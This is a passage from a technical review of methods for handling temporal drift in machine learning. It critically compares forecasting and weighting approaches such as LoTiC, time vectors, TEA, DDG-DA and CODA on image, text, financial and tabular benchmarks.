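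LoTiC is clearly better on portraits, even though the test period is slightly longer than the training period. With the two smaller language models, it beats the better of the two simple models by 0.7 to 4.8 points. With LLaMA-3, its 0.3-point lead on headlines is within the spread between runs, and on paper titles the incrementally updated model beats it by more than the spread.

The developers also built a task in which a model reads the opening of a news article and writes the next sentence. The model is trained on articles from 2012–2017 and tested on articles from 2018–2021. They score it with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words the output and the real sentence share in the same order. With Qwen3, LoTiC scored 13.0 and the pooled model scored 11.4. With LLaMA-3, the scores were 14.3 and 12.2. Madaan and colleagues distrust ROUGE-L for tests over time because it depends more on word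 choice than on meaning, so this gain is harder to interpret than the others.

The other forecasting methods did not share LoTiC's success on portraits. With DINOv2-B, the incrementally updated model was the strongest of LoTiC's eight competitors, at 11.7%. None of the forecasting
methods beat that figure, whether DRAIN, Koodos and FreKoo applied to adapters, prompt forecasting, or a method that averages models from different dates.

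LoTiC's result depends on which core it uses. The constant rule gave 9.3%, a core computed from the date by a small network gave 11.5% (hardly better than the incrementally updated model), and a recurrent core gave 12.9%. The developers recommend matching the core to the kind of change one expects, but a user in 1969 would have had to guess what kind of change was coming.

Part of LoTiC's gain on portraits could come from better use of the past rather than from extrapolation. LoTiC trains on all the years while letting the model differ between them, so its model for 1969 may already be better than the pooled and incrementally updated ones. Setting the date to 1969 for every test year and measuring how much the error rises would show how much the extrapolation adds, but the developers don't report this test.

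### Outdated models and harder data

Accuracy can fall after the cut-off because the model is out of date, or because the later examples are harder for any model. A forecast can only help with the first. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, propose to separate the two by comparing an old model with one trained on the later period itself. Let $A(t,\tau)$ be the accuracy in period $\tau$ of a model trained at time $t$. Their *temporal transfer ratio* is

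$$g(t,\tau) = \frac{A(t,\tau)}{A(\tau,\tau)},$$

capped at 1 in case the old model happens to be better. If an old model scores 72% and a new one 80%, the ratio is 0.9. If even the new model only manages 72%, the ratio is 1 and there was nothing to gain from updating. The *temporal adaptation score* does the same for several future periods at once, dividing the old model's average accuracy by the average of the new ones.

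The main example is the portraits around 1970. One model scored about 99% on portraits from its own period and about 77% on later ones, but its adaptation score was about 90%. This implies that models trained on the later years would be only about 86% accurate. Of the 22 points lost, about 13 would then come from harder portraits and 9 from an outdated model.

A control experiment by Yao and colleagues suggests the opposite. On portraits from 1970 onward, a model trained on earlier years got 82.0% right, and one trained on a mixture of all years got 94.6%. Accuracy within the training years was 98.0%, so by this calculation harder portraits account for about 3 points of the loss and outdated training for about 13. The two experiments use different models and test periods, and each may be biased. Yao and colleagues don't make clear whether they kept the test portraits out of the mixed training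 set, and any overlap would make the later years look too easy. Iovine and colleagues' reference model may have had too few examples from its own year, which would make the same years look too hard. It is therefore unclear how much of the 1970 drop a forecast could have prevented.

The scores are less ambiguous for continually updated models. On portraits from 1930 to 2013, the incrementally updated model was about 92.4% accurate on the years that followed each update, and its average adaptation score was 96.2%. A model trained on those later years would have reached about 96%. Even a perfect forecast would have gained only around four points in the stream test, which Madaan and colleagues used.

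Iovine and colleagues add two measures of how long a model lasts, which need more careful interpretation. The *stability horizon* is the largest number of periods ahead at which $g$ still reaches some threshold $\delta$, so a model that falls below $\delta$ for a few years and then recovers can still have a long horizon. For satellite images they set $\delta = 0.6$, which allows a model to lose 40% of the attainable accuracy. With this threshold, the incrementally updated model lasts 5.1 years on average.

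The *drift horizon* is the number of years until a running total of changes in accuracy passes a limit. Each year adds the distance between that year's accuracy and the starting value, minus a small allowance. Improvements count as well as losses, and the measure doesn't use the reference model, so it can't distinguish an outdated model from harder data. For the incrementally updated model, the drift horizon averages 6.4 years. But in eight of the ten starting years the total never passed the limit within the six years of testing, and Iovine and colleagues entered a 7 for each. The average therefore mostly reflects that convention and isn't evidence that drift sets in after six years.

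All of these measures need labels from the later periods, so an operator can use them to explain a past loss but not to check whether her model is out of date today.

### How much the choice of network matters

Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, compare kinds of network rather than ways of updating them. They train each network on all data up to a given year and test it on every other period. They define a network's *decay* as its average drop in performance from its own period to later ones.

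On portraits, the networks that are most accurate at first lose the most accuracy over time. Convolutional networks, which classify images using small local patterns, reach 92.8% on the period they were trained on and lose almost 14 points on later years. Pretrained image networks, kept frozen except for a final layer, start lower and lose 7.9 to 10.4 points. A small network with no built-in image structure starts at 69.3% and loses only 7.1 points, but its 62.3% on later years is still below the convolutional networks' average of about 79.0%. At the longest gaps between training and test years, accuracy falls close to chance for all of them.

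Holzinger and Colletti think the details that best separate the classes in one era are also the first to lose their meaning. Maps of which pixels influence the output give this some support. As the training cut-off moves from 1950 to 1970, a convolutional network comes to rely on a small area around the eyes, whereas the network without spatial structure uses the whole image, including the background. However, the kinds of network also differ in size, and on portraits the smallest versions tend to lose less than larger ones of the same kind, so size may explain part of the difference.

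Holzinger and Colletti's paper-classification task is easier than Wild-Time's because it has seven subjects and includes abstracts as well as titles. Most kinds of network lose only about three points on it, on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect performance scores 100. They suggest that drift had little effect because the underlying pretrained language model had already learned the later vocabulary.

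The choice of network matters for the LoTiC results too. LoTiC's test uses the same 21,439 later portraits as Yao and colleagues' fixed test. A pooled convolutional network misclassifies 20.5% of them, and a pooled DINOv2-B misclassifies 13.8%. Changing the network therefore cut the error by 6.7 percentage points without any forecasting, and LoTiC cut it by another 4.5.

### Whether the two studies disagree

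Madaan and colleagues conclude that nothing they tried consistently improves on the incrementally updated model, while LoTiC's developers conclude that forecasting works on natural data. The two studies share three datasets but hardly any methods. LoTiC didn't exist when Madaan and colleagues ran their tests, and LoTiC's developers didn't try simple extrapolation from the last two sets of weights. That extrapolation uses one noisy difference in millions of weights, whereas LoTiC estimates a few thousand changing numbers from every period at once. LoTiC is also allowed to reuse all the old data, which Madaan and colleagues' learner is not.

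The tests also differ in how far ahead the models must predict. In the stream test, the model for portraits is at most ten years old, and its error is 7.4%. In LoTiC's test, the incrementally updated model stops learning in 1969 and must classify portraits from as late as 2013. Its error is 11.7%, even with a stronger network. The longer gap gives both the trend and any mistake about it more time to affect the results.

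The single cut-off is a reason for some caution. LoTiC's developers took their splits from Wild-Time, where Yao and colleagues had picked the dates with the largest loss in performance. A method that reduces such losses will look better at those dates than at typical ones. The standard deviations don't address this problem, because repeated runs with the same cut-off only measure randomness in training. Both studies chose their settings without future data. Madaan and colleagues tested settings by forecasting one period ahead within the observed data, while LoTiC's developers used held-out examples from the observed years, which favors settings that fit the past more than settings that predict what comes next.

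The results do conflict on whether incremental updating beats pooling for DistilBERT on paper titles. It wins by 4.5 points in Madaan and colleagues' stream test and by 4.4 in Yao and colleagues' fixed test, but loses by 2.8 in LoTiC's comparison. LoTiC's developers used a subset with about 10,600 titles a year, roughly a tenth of the full data. With fewer examples per year, it helps to train on data from further back, so pooling should do relatively better, which could explain the difference. Their incremental training may also have caused more forgetting. Ordinary incremental updating in Yao and colleagues' test had an error of 49.7% on the same years, lower than LoTiC's 51.8%. Yao and colleagues used a larger training set, so the comparison is unequal, but it suggests that LoTiC's lead on paper titles is partly due to a weak baseline.

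So the studies are compatible. Repeating the last change in all the weights hurts performance, but a constant rule fitted to forty years of portraits helped after 1970. Running LoTiC in the stream test, with a new cut-off every year, would show whether that benefit depended on the choice of 1970.

### Why portraits might reward a trend more than headlines

With the larger networks, LoTiC has a clear lead on portraits but almost none on headlines. Nobody has tested why, so the explanation that follows is conjecture.

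The portrait record is longer than the headline record. Suppose a quantity follows a straight line over time and each period's estimate of it has error variance $\sigma^2$. Fitting the line to four years of headlines and extending it three years gives an error variance of $4.3\sigma^2$ in the last year. Fitting it to 20 periods of portraits and extending it by 22 gives only $1.5\sigma^2$. The headlines do supply about 8,900 training examples per period, compared with about 700 for the portraits, so sampling error should be smaller for headlines. But more headlines from 2015 don't help if 2015 was an unusual year for news, and three observed changes are barely enough to distinguish a trend from a coincidence.

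The changes also seem to differ in kind. Hairstyles and photographic conventions spread through a population over years, and one graduating class looks much like the one before. News changes with events. One training headline in the technology category is about an app that failed Mitt Romney's presidential campaign, and a later test headline is about a Tesla that crashed, possibly on autopilot. No gradual trend connects the two. Changes in paper titles may fall between these two kinds. Yao and colleagues mention that work on attacks against neural networks once belonged mainly to computer security and gradually moved into machine learning. A learner could in principle follow this change in labels.

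Pretraining may have left much less to forecast. Meta released LLaMA-3 in 2024, and its training text very probably includes news and papers from the test years. If so, the model has already seen language from those years, and the split withholds only the labels. This would fit the pooled error on headlines, which is 19.3% with LLaMA-3 and 29.2% with the much older DistilBERT, though LLaMA-3 is also over a hundred times larger.

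In Yao and colleagues' fixed test, models trained on portraits up to 1970 were more accurate on those from 1991–1996 than on those from 1981–1986. If the portraits had kept moving away from the training years, accuracy should have kept falling. Perhaps some fashions of the 1970s and 1980s went out again. If so, a learner that extended the trend of the 1960s in a straight line would have overshot. LoTiC's rule allows curved paths that slow down or turn back, but its developers report only the average over all 44 years, so we can't tell whether the rule helped before any such reversal, after it, or throughout.

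## Language models fine-tuned by period: combining weights from different dates

In the news experiments by Madaan and colleagues, extrapolated weights did worse than the latest ones. *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models* (Nylund, Gururangan and Smith, 2023) used similar arithmetic on the same family of language models, T5, and reported improvements on years for which the model had no training data. The main difference is that Madaan and colleagues' learner had only past data, while Nylund and colleagues filled gaps between two years for which they had data and used text from later years to help move models to those years.

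### Time vectors

Nylund and colleagues fine-tune the pretrained network separately on each year or month, then subtract the pretrained weights:

$$v_t = \theta_t - \theta_{\text{pre}}.$$

A *time vector* $v_t$ is the difference between the weights of a model fine-tuned on text from period $t$ and the pretrained weights. Adding this vector to the pretrained weights gives back the model for period $t$, and adding a mixture of several time vectors gives a new model without further training.

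The experiments use three sizes of T5, the largest with three billion weights. The main tasks are predicting the text of news articles from 2012–2016, summarizing news from the same years, and classifying political affiliation in data from 2015–2020. Drift is severe in the last task, where the smallest T5 model had an F1 score of 0.59 on 2020 data when trained on 2015 data, compared with 0.80 when trained on 2020 data.

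Every fine-tuning run starts from the same pretrained weights, which helps keep the models comparable without a chain of sequential updates. Similarity between neighboring years is also more informative because the runs are separate. If the vectors for 2013 and 2014 are more alike than those for 2012 and 2016, the likely reason is the data. In sequential training, neighboring weights are close partly because each run starts from the previous run's weights.

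The cosine similarity between two time vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, falls roughly linearly with the number of years between them. Performance falls with it. For news text, the correlation between similarity and relative perplexity was between −0.74 and −0.87, depending on network size, so models with more similar vectors predicted better. For the two labeled tasks, the correlation between similarity and performance was between 0.63 and 0.67. These correlations are probably somewhat inflated by comparisons of each model with itself, where similarity is 1 by definition and performance is at its best. A monthly version of the calculation includes these comparisons, and the reported significance levels suggest that the yearly versions do too.

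The monthly comparison also shows a small yearly cycle. A model fine-tuned on one month of news did relatively well on the same calendar month in other years. Its advantage over a model from an unrelated month was about a seventh as large as that of a model fine-tuned on the test month itself.

None of this shows that the weights follow a trend. For two vectors of equal length $L$, the cosine similarity is

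$$1 - \frac{\lVert v_s - v_t\rVert^2}{2L^2}.$$

The reported pattern looks more like a random walk than steady movement in one direction. In a random walk, the squared distance between the vectors grows in proportion to the time gap, so similarity falls linearly. If the vectors moved steadily in one direction, the squared distance would grow with the square of the gap, and similarity would fall slowly at first and then faster. However, five or six years of data can't settle this, and a curved path could produce a similar pattern.

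### Filling a gap between two known years

Suppose an archive has data from 2012 and 2016 but nothing in between. Nylund and colleagues mix the two years' time vectors, $a\,v_{2012} + (1-a)\,v_{2016}$ with $a$ between 0 and 1, and test the result on the missing years. The table shows the largest network's average scores on those missing years. For political affiliation, the known years are instead 2015 and 2020.

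| Model | News text, perplexity (lower is better) | Summaries, ROUGE-L | Political affiliation, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year only | 13.92 | 38.56 | 0.689 |
| Last year only | 13.84 | 35.09 | 0.697 |
| Equal mixture | 13.77 | 38.86 | 0.777 |
| Best mixture for each missing year | 13.75 | 40.11 | 0.794 |
| Trained on the missing year itself | 13.65 | 42.36 | 0.834 |

The equal mixture uses no data from the missing years. It closes 58% of the gap between the better end year and a model trained on the missing year for political affiliation, 37% for news text, and only 8% for summaries. Finding the best mixture requires data from the missing years, so that row shows what ideal tuning could achieve. However, the best proportions generally favored the nearer end year, so a user could make a reasonable guess from the dates.

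Interpolation can work even if the changes have no trend. In the threshold example, suppose the monthly steps are independent with variance $\tau^2$, and the operator has noisy estimates from two months that are four months apart. If she uses either one for the month halfway between them, her expected squared error is $2\tau^2 + \sigma^2$. Averaging them halves this to $\tau^2 + \sigma^2/2$. If she uses the same two estimates to forecast four months past the later one, repeating the observed change gives an expected squared error of $8\tau^2 + 5\sigma^2$, compared with $4\tau^2 + \sigma^2$ for keeping the later estimate. With the same data and the same random movement, interpolation lowers the error and extrapolation raises it, so success in filling gaps is no evidence that forecasting will work.

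Mixing weights is also a poor substitute for training on the available data. When Nylund and colleagues averaged the time vectors of all years for the smallest network, the resulting model had an average F1 of 0.61 on political affiliation across those years, compared with 0.71 for the best single-year model and 0.79 for a model trained on all years together. On news text and summaries, the averaged model was also worse than both. The gap experiment lacks a comparison with a model trained on the data of both end years together.

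### Reaching a later year with its unlabeled text

Raw text from a new year is available long before anyone has labeled it. Suppose a developer has news summaries for 2012 and wants a summarizer for 2016, for which she has only articles. Nylund and colleagues fine-tune one language model on plain text from 2012 and another on plain text from 2016, which gives the time vectors $u_{2012}$ and $u_{2016}$. They then estimate the summarizer's missing vector by analogy:

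$$v_{2016} \approx c_1 v_{2012} + (c_2 u_{2016} - c_3 u_{2012}).$$

With $c_2 = c_3$, the bracket is proportional to the change in a plain language model's weights when its training text is four years newer. The method assumes that the summarizer needs roughly the same change.

This method updated a 2012 summarizer to each year up to 2016 and, using Twitter text for the second task, a 2015 classifier of political affiliation to each year up to 2020. The improvement over the old model generally grew with the number of years between the original and target dates, and was larger for the two bigger networks. On political affiliation, the smallest network did not improve, and the middle one did worse than the old model in 2016 and 2017 but improved in 2019 and 2020.

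The difficulty is in how they chose the three factors. They tried nine values for $c_1$ and six each for $c_2$ and $c_3$, which makes 324 combinations, and reported the best result for each target year. To know which combination is best, one needs labels from the target year, and these are exactly what the method is supposed to do without. The highest of 324 scores is also likely to be too high by chance. It is telling that the middle network lost to the old model in two years despite this advantage. (The old model itself was not among the combinations, because $c_2$ and $c_3$ were always at least 0.1.)

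Some of the gain doesn't depend on the newer text either. Multiplying $v_{2012}$ by a well-chosen factor, without any language-model vectors, also improved performance on many tasks, which surprised Nylund and colleagues. The full analogy was generally better, especially for distant years, so the newer text probably contributes something.

Without the later labels, the developer would have to choose the factors in advance, perhaps by trying out the update on an earlier pair of years. Nylund and colleagues don't report such a test, so we don't know how much she could expect to gain. Without the later text, she can't calculate $u_{2016}$ and has to forecast it from earlier vectors, and Madaan and colleagues' extrapolation failed at this same problem. She can still use the finding that models from nearby dates are similar, but that is mainly a reason to use the latest model.

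Unlabeled text may still be very useful when labels are slow to arrive, because it can reveal some changes in meaning as well as in topic. If one party's supporters take up a slogan, for example, it starts to appear next to their other vocabulary, and a language model can learn the association from unlabeled messages. But a model can't learn from articles alone that editors have started to prefer longer summaries.

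### Reaching a later year with nothing from it

Nylund and colleagues also took the small 2015 classifier of political affiliation and replaced parts of it with weights from the 2020 version. Replacing the word embeddings, the layer that turns words into numbers, left its F1 on 2020 data at 0.59. Replacing everything except the embeddings raised it to 0.80, but replacing only the attention layers or only the feed-forward layers gave no more than 0.62. If drift affects most of the network in this way, a method that forecasts only the final classification layer will miss much of its effect.

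Liu, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging*, try to adjust the whole network without forecasting every weight. Their method, TEA, has four steps:

1. Train a pooled model on all past periods.
2. Fine-tune it on one period at a time, from the most recent to the earliest, with a penalty on changes to weights that mattered before. For each period, average five snapshots taken during fine-tuning. The result is that period's *expert*.
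3. Subtract the pooled model from each expert and find the few directions in which the differences vary most. Each expert is now a point in a space of at most ten dimensions. Forecast each coordinate separately with a standard time-series model (ARIMA), which predicts the next change from the last change and the last forecast error.
4. Measure each expert's distance $d_i$ from the forecast point and average the experts with weights proportional to $(d_{\max} - d_i)^r$, where $d_{\max}$ is the largest distance. A larger $r$ concentrates the average on the closest experts.

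The weights are never negative and sum to one, so the final model is a mixture of past experts. Suppose four experts lie on a line at positions 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the forecast position is 5. With $r=5$, the value used for text, the weights are 0, 0.4%, 12% and 88%, which puts the mixture at 3.88, slightly behind the latest expert even though the forecast was one step ahead of it. A forecast of 4 or 50 would give the same weights, because moving the forecast further out adds the same amount to every distance. The forecast changes the mixture only if it moves back toward an earlier expert, for example to 3. With more than one dimension, the distances depend on the forecast in more complicated ways, but the mixture still can't leave the range of the past experts.

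This caution makes sense because the forecast is based on so little data. The headline data cover four training years, so the time-series model has to estimate two coefficients and a noise level from three changes per coordinate.

The table gives error rates on future periods, in percent, converted from accuracies. The second column shows the expert for the latest period, which is the pooled model fine-tuned on the most recent data. CLEAR is a collection of dated, user-uploaded photographs with 10 or 100 classes.

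| Data | Pooled | Latest expert | Equal average of experts | TEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits | 11.5 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Rotated digits | 7.9 | 7.8 | 7.4 | 5.5 |
| Satellite images | 40.2 | 39.5 | 39.5 | 37.6 |
| CLEAR, 10 classes | 18.8 | 18.5 | 17.9 | 16.8 |
| CLEAR, 100 classes | 36.8 | 36.8 | 33.7 | 33.0 |
| Headlines | 28.5 | 28.7 | 28.6 | 27.9 |
| Paper titles | 47.6 | 45.4 | 46.2 | 44.8 |

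TEA beats the pooled model on every dataset, by 3.1 percentage points on average. But most of the gain comes from fine-tuning on the most recent period for portraits and paper titles, and from plain averaging for the 100-class photographs. The distance-based weights improve on the better of these two methods by 0.5 to 1.9 points. On headlines, an incrementally updated model has an error of 28.0%, about the same as TEA's, and on portraits gradient interpolation does better than TEA, with an error of 3.6%.

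Even the small remaining gain may not come from the forecast. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the weights, so that the experts furthest from the forecast counted most, average accuracy fell below that of the pooled model. When they shuffled the training periods, error rose by about half a point on portraits and 1.6 points on satellite images. Both results show that the dates carry useful information, but fixed weights that decline with age would use that information too. Without a comparison against such weights, we can't tell whether forecasting the path adds anything beyond favoring recent experts.

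The method adds little training time. Liu and colleagues report an average training time 1.33 times that of the pooled model, but most of the increase comes from the two smallest datasets, where training time doubled from about one minute to two. On the other five, training took 3% to 10% longer.

Prompt forecasting further reduces what has to be predicted. *Prompting-based Temporal Domain Generalization* trains a network on all periods, freezes it, and then learns a prompt for each period, a short list of numbers that the network receives along with every input. A second small network predicts the next period's prompt from the earlier ones. On electricity demand, this reduced the error from 22.5% for the same network without prompts to 10.6%. A prompting method that doesn't model drift reached 12.3%, so forecasting accounts for at most a small part of the improvement. On the rotating moons,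 the method did worse than DRAIN, with an error of 8.1% against 3.2%. On cryptocurrency data, it roughly matched the most accurate version of DRAIN while using 94,000 parameters instead of 254 million and training in 12 minutes instead of 47. Although prompts come from language modeling, these experiments use tables and time series, so they provide little evidence about text.

In LoTiC's test on portraits, neither TEA nor prompt forecasting beat the incrementally updated model. The longer horizon may partly explain TEA's result. Liu and colleagues trained on portraits up to 1993 and tested on the following twenty years, whereas LoTiC's test trains on portraits up to 1969 and tests on later ones up to 2013. A mixture of experts trained on portraits from before 1970 can't extrapolate beyond those experts, even when the trend is clear, and the resulting error should grow as the test portraits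 get later. This explanation is a guess, because the two tests also use very different networks.

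## Share prices and business records: change that partly repeats

When past conditions return, a mixture of past models like TEA's can be enough. Electricity use has daily, weekly and yearly cycles, and share markets rise and fall repeatedly, though on no fixed schedule. A learner has to predict which earlier months the next one will resemble, and these may not be the most recent.

Suppose the best value of a coefficient follows a smooth yearly wave between −1 and 1, and the learner measures it exactly each month. The table shows the average squared error of several simple forecasts.

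| Forecast | One month ahead | Six months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Average of whole past years | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average of the last six months | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Latest month | 0.13 | 2.00 |
| Latest month plus the last change, repeated | 0.04 | 8.43 |
| Same calendar month last year | 0 | 0 |

A six-month window does worse than ignoring time, because the wave has moved on by the time the window fills. Extrapolating the last change works well for a month and very badly for half a year. A model fitted to one month and then frozen also does badly, with an average squared error between 0.5 and 1.5 over the following years, depending on the month.

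### Weighting past data to resemble the next month

*DDG-DA* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2022) trains a small network to give each past example a weight. An ordinary forecasting model then trains on the weighted examples to predict share prices.

For shares, each exercise consists of two years of data and the period that followed. Exercises whose follow-up periods fall in 2011–2015 train the weighting network, and those in 2016–2020 test it. The network computes the weights from numbers that measure how closely each stretch of the two years resembles each of several recent periods.

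To learn which weights are good, the method has to fit a model with them and check that model on the next period. Fitting a large model every time would be slow, so Li and colleagues use linear regression as a stand-in during this training. If $X$ contains the past inputs, $y$ their labels and $Q$ the weights on its diagonal, the fitted coefficients are

$$\phi = (X^\top Q X)^{-1} X^\top Q\, y.$$

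Because this is an explicit formula, the method can calculate how a small change in any weight would alter the squared error on the next period. It uses this calculation to adjust the weighting network over all the 2011–2015 exercises together. The method focuses on changes in $P(Y \mid X)$ and assumes that the inputs change little.

DDG-DA can anticipate only a return to earlier conditions or a blend of them, because its weights, like TEA's, can't be negative. Suppose a model has a single input, and the slope relating it to the label was 1 in one past period and −1 in another, with equally spread inputs. If the first period gets a share $q$ of the weight, the fitted slope is $2q-1$. To match a future slope of 0.6, the share should be 0.8. Matching a future slope of 1.4 would require a negative weight on the second period.

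Li and colleagues define *predictable concept drift* as drift that follows a pattern because of seasons and recurring circumstances. As evidence, they plot data from successive periods as points on a map. Most consecutive periods lie close together, with occasional jumps. But a random walk would look similar, as it would in the plots of saved weights, so the map doesn't show that the next change is predictable.

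### What the weights gained

The share test covers about 4,000 Chinese stocks. A simulated investor holds 50 of them and trades daily on the model's forecasts, paying transaction costs. The electricity data come from 370 customers, and the third task is to forecast sunlight for solar power. Except for the two methods listed just before DDG-DA, all methods in the table use LightGBM, a forecasting model that combines many decision trees.

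| Method | Yearly return above the market index | Electricity error | Solar: improvement on a simple persistence forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular retraining, equal weights | 17.5% | 18.8% | 7.3% |
| Weights that fall linearly with age | 17.4% | 18.4% | 9.4% |
| Weights that fall exponentially with age | 18.5% | 18.4% | 9.3% |
| Adaptive random forest | 19.9% | 17.3% | 8.6% |
| Condor | 21.6% | – | – |
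| DDG-DA | 25.7% | 16.2% | 12.1% |

Unlike TEA, DDG-DA was compared with weights based on age. It beats them on all three tasks, so its gain comes from more than favoring recent data. This makes sense for electricity. The learner keeps one year of data, so last year's counterpart of the coming week is among its oldest examples, which age-based weights discount most. Li and colleagues show the network's weights only for shares, so it is unknown whether the network gives these electricity examples more weight.

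The adaptive random forest, which updates its trees when it detects drift, did better than regular retraining on all three tasks. This doesn't establish that updating in response to drift is better than retraining on a schedule, because the two methods also use different forecasting models. Condor keeps old models and reweights them, which is another way to benefit when earlier conditions return.

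The 25.7% return overstates what one should expect from the weighting. Li and colleagues repeated the test with seven forecasting models. DDG-DA had a higher return than exponential age weights with all of them, but its lead was 7.1 percentage points with LightGBM, while the median lead was only 1.3 points. With two of the recurrent networks, the lead was 0.6 and 0.2 points. The choice of model mattered more for electricity, where one recurrent network with equal weights had an error of 13.3%, lower than LightGBM's with DDG-DA. All the returns come from one market over one five-year period, and the results don't include a measure of how much they varied between runs.

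A case study from the share data suggests that the network responds to changes already under way more than it forecasts them. Near the start of the crash of early 2016, when the newest data already showed a fall, it gave more weight to earlier periods of falling prices. At another date, it gave more weight to recent data and little to a past slump. This is useful because the learner can use a few days of falling prices to select relevant older data. But it works only once the change has begun, and only if the two years of memory contain a similar episode.

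When Li and colleagues made the correct coefficients jump to random new values, DDG-DA no longer reliably did well compared with the other methods. They also point out that the weighting network relies on the pattern of drift staying the same. If conditions used to return every few months and now return every few years, what the network learned from 2011–2015 may produce poor weights.

### Simulating data that have not occurred yet

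One year later, *CODA* generated new rows, which reweighting can't do. It describes each past period with a matrix of the relations between features, and a recurrent network predicts the next matrix. A second network then generates rows that resemble the latest period's data while matching the predicted matrix.

Removing the predicted matrix raised the method's error to about that of the last-period model. On electricity demand (a different dataset from DDG-DA's), the error rose from 10.3% to 26.5%, compared with 25.8% for the last-period model. On appliance energy use, it rose from 4.6 to 9.5, compared with 9.1. Without the forecast, the method mostly reproduces the latest period. Because the rest of the procedure stayed the same, this is clearer evidence for forecasting than most of the methods so far have provided.

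The evidence is limited, however, because each dataset has only one test period. For electricity demand, that period is 673 half-hours, or about two weeks. With an error near 10%, the sampling error is about 1.2 percentage points, so *CODA*'s lead of 2.4 points over DRAIN is suggestive at best. Its much larger lead over the last-period model is unlikely to be due to chance, at least for those two weeks. On online news popularity, *CODA* did worse than the pooled model, as DRAIN had. Its error was 36.5% with a neural network and 41.8% with decision trees.

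The supporting theorem also proves only that similar distributions have similar correlation matrices. The method relies on the reverse, that rows with the right correlations will have nearly the right distribution. That doesn't follow, because many different datasets share the same correlations. The tests leave out DDG-DA, so we don't know whether generating new rows works better than choosing old ones well.

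### Giving the model the date

*Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (Cai and Ye, 2025), a more recent paper on business tables, builds on a method the pair had published earlier that year. Like prospective ERM, that method gives the model the date as an extra input, encoded as a trend and a set of waves with yearly, monthly, daily and hourly periods.

Their newer method uses the date to rescale the inputs. The idea is that some values only have meaning relative to their time. If the typical salary rises from 40,000 to 50,000, someone who earned 60,000 before needs 75,000 to be in the same relative position. For each feature $x_i$, a small network computes three numbers from the date $t$, and the model receives

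$$\tilde x_i = \gamma_i(t)\,\mathrm{YJ}\big(x_i;\lambda_i(t)\big) + \beta_i(t).$$

Here $\gamma_i$ stretches or shrinks the values, $\beta_i$ shifts them, and $\mathrm{YJ}$ is a standard transformation that increases or reduces a distribution's skew, depending on $\lambda_i$. In the salary example, $\gamma$ could fall from 1/40,000 to 1/50,000. For a future date, the network computes $\gamma_i$, $\beta_i$ and $\lambda_i$ from the date alone, so it is extrapolating in the sense used here.

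Cai and Ye tested 20 models on TabReD, a collection of eight datasets with dated records, including loan defaults, housing prices and delivery times. TabM is an ensemble of neural networks. CatBoost and XGBoost combine decision trees, and they don't use the date representation in this test. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random defaulted loan above a random loan that didn't default, so higher is better. For the rank and the two errors, lower is better.

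| Model | Average rank | Loan defaults, AUC | Housing, error | Weather, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 4.4 | 0.862 | 0.2292 | 1.465 |
| XGBoost | 6.4 | 0.864 | 0.2262 | 1.470 |
| TabM | 7.3 | 0.829 | 0.2306 | 1.489 |
| TabM, date as input | 5.1 | 0.836 | 0.2321 | 1.481 |
| TabM, rescaled by date | 3.5 | 0.846 | 0.2285 | 1.479 |

Rescaling gave TabM the best average rank. The rescaled TabM beats CatBoost on five datasets, ties on one, and loses on loan defaults and weather. Cai and Ye therefore overstate the result when they write that, for the first time to their knowledge, a neural method consistently outperforms tree-based ones here. The gain over ordinary TabM is also not statistically significant at the usual 5% level ($p = 0.063$). For a plain neural network the gain is significant and averages 2.1%, but that network performed much worse to begin with and still performs worse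 than the best tree models.

The choice of validation data, which a developer uses to pick settings and decide when to stop training, can matter as much. In TabReD's original split, the validation data come from the period just before the test period. For weather, the validation data are from June and the test data are from July, so the model never trains on June. Choosing the validation data at random instead returns most of the latest rows to the training set. Training on this fresher data, without any information about drift, improved XGBoost's results on six of the eight datasets. Its error on housing fell by 7%, and its AUC on a dataset of shopping offers rose from 0.576 to 0.620.

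Rescaling also helped less with that random split. TabM's average rank was 4.0 without the date, 3.75 with the date as input and 3.5 with rescaling. Some of the date's benefit in the main test may therefore depend on how the developer divides the data.

### More rows from the wrong months

In *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026) trained models on 10,000 to about ten million rows from each of eight datasets. More rows usually helped. Going from 10,000 to nine million rows cut XGBoost's error by 2.5% when predicting how long a restaurant takes to cook an order. On anonymized market data from a trading firm, the gains largely stopped at around one million rows.

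In these experiments the rows came from the whole training period. The researchers then restricted the period, to see what happens when the additional rows all come from unsuitable months:

- The weather models trained only on rows from late spring 2023 and had to predict July.
- The flight-delay models trained on flights from March to December 2020, during the pandemic, and had to predict delays in 2024.
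- The cooking-time models trained on the earliest quarter of the record.

In each case, the developer also had 5,000 to 40,000 labeled rows from shortly before the test period, such as June weather or flights from 2023. The researchers trained an ordinary neural network on the old rows and used the recent ones to choose its settings and decide when to stop training. TabPFN v3.5, a pretrained network, takes labeled rows as part of its input and predicts new rows without further training, so they gave it the old and recent rows together.

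Adding old rows eventually made TabPFN's predictions worse on all three datasets. Recent rows helped a lot when there were few old ones, but helped less as old rows outnumbered them. The neural network was generally stable or improved with more old rows, and the number of recent rows it had for validation made little difference. Rubachev and colleagues report these results as curves, which show the direction of the effects more reliably than their size. The two models also differ in many other ways, so their different results may not be due only to how each used the recent rows.

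The choice of validation rows also mattered in the unrestricted data once there were about a million rows. When Rubachev and colleagues chose a neural network's settings using rows from the old period instead of later ones, more training data improved its predictions for the old period but could worsen them for the new one. LightGBM was less affected. At smaller sizes, the choice usually made little difference. Rubachev and colleagues changed only the validation rows, whereas the random split in TabReD also moved fresh rows into training, so its success doesn't contradict their result.

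None of these models extrapolated, and the restricted windows suggest that doing so would have been hard. A model that learned how the data changed over ten months of 2020 would have had to project those changes to the middle of 2024, a period four times as long as its record. The trend in those months also resulted from a break, a kind of change that hospital records show more fully.

### When one year fits both a trend and a season

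Suppose a delivery company's model underestimates delivery times by 10, 12, 14 and 16 minutes in the four quarters of its first year. Traffic may be getting steadily worse, in which case the error should keep growing in the second year. Or deliveries may slow down toward the end of every year and recover in January, in which case the error should drop back and then grow again. Both explanations fit the first year's data exactly.

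| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
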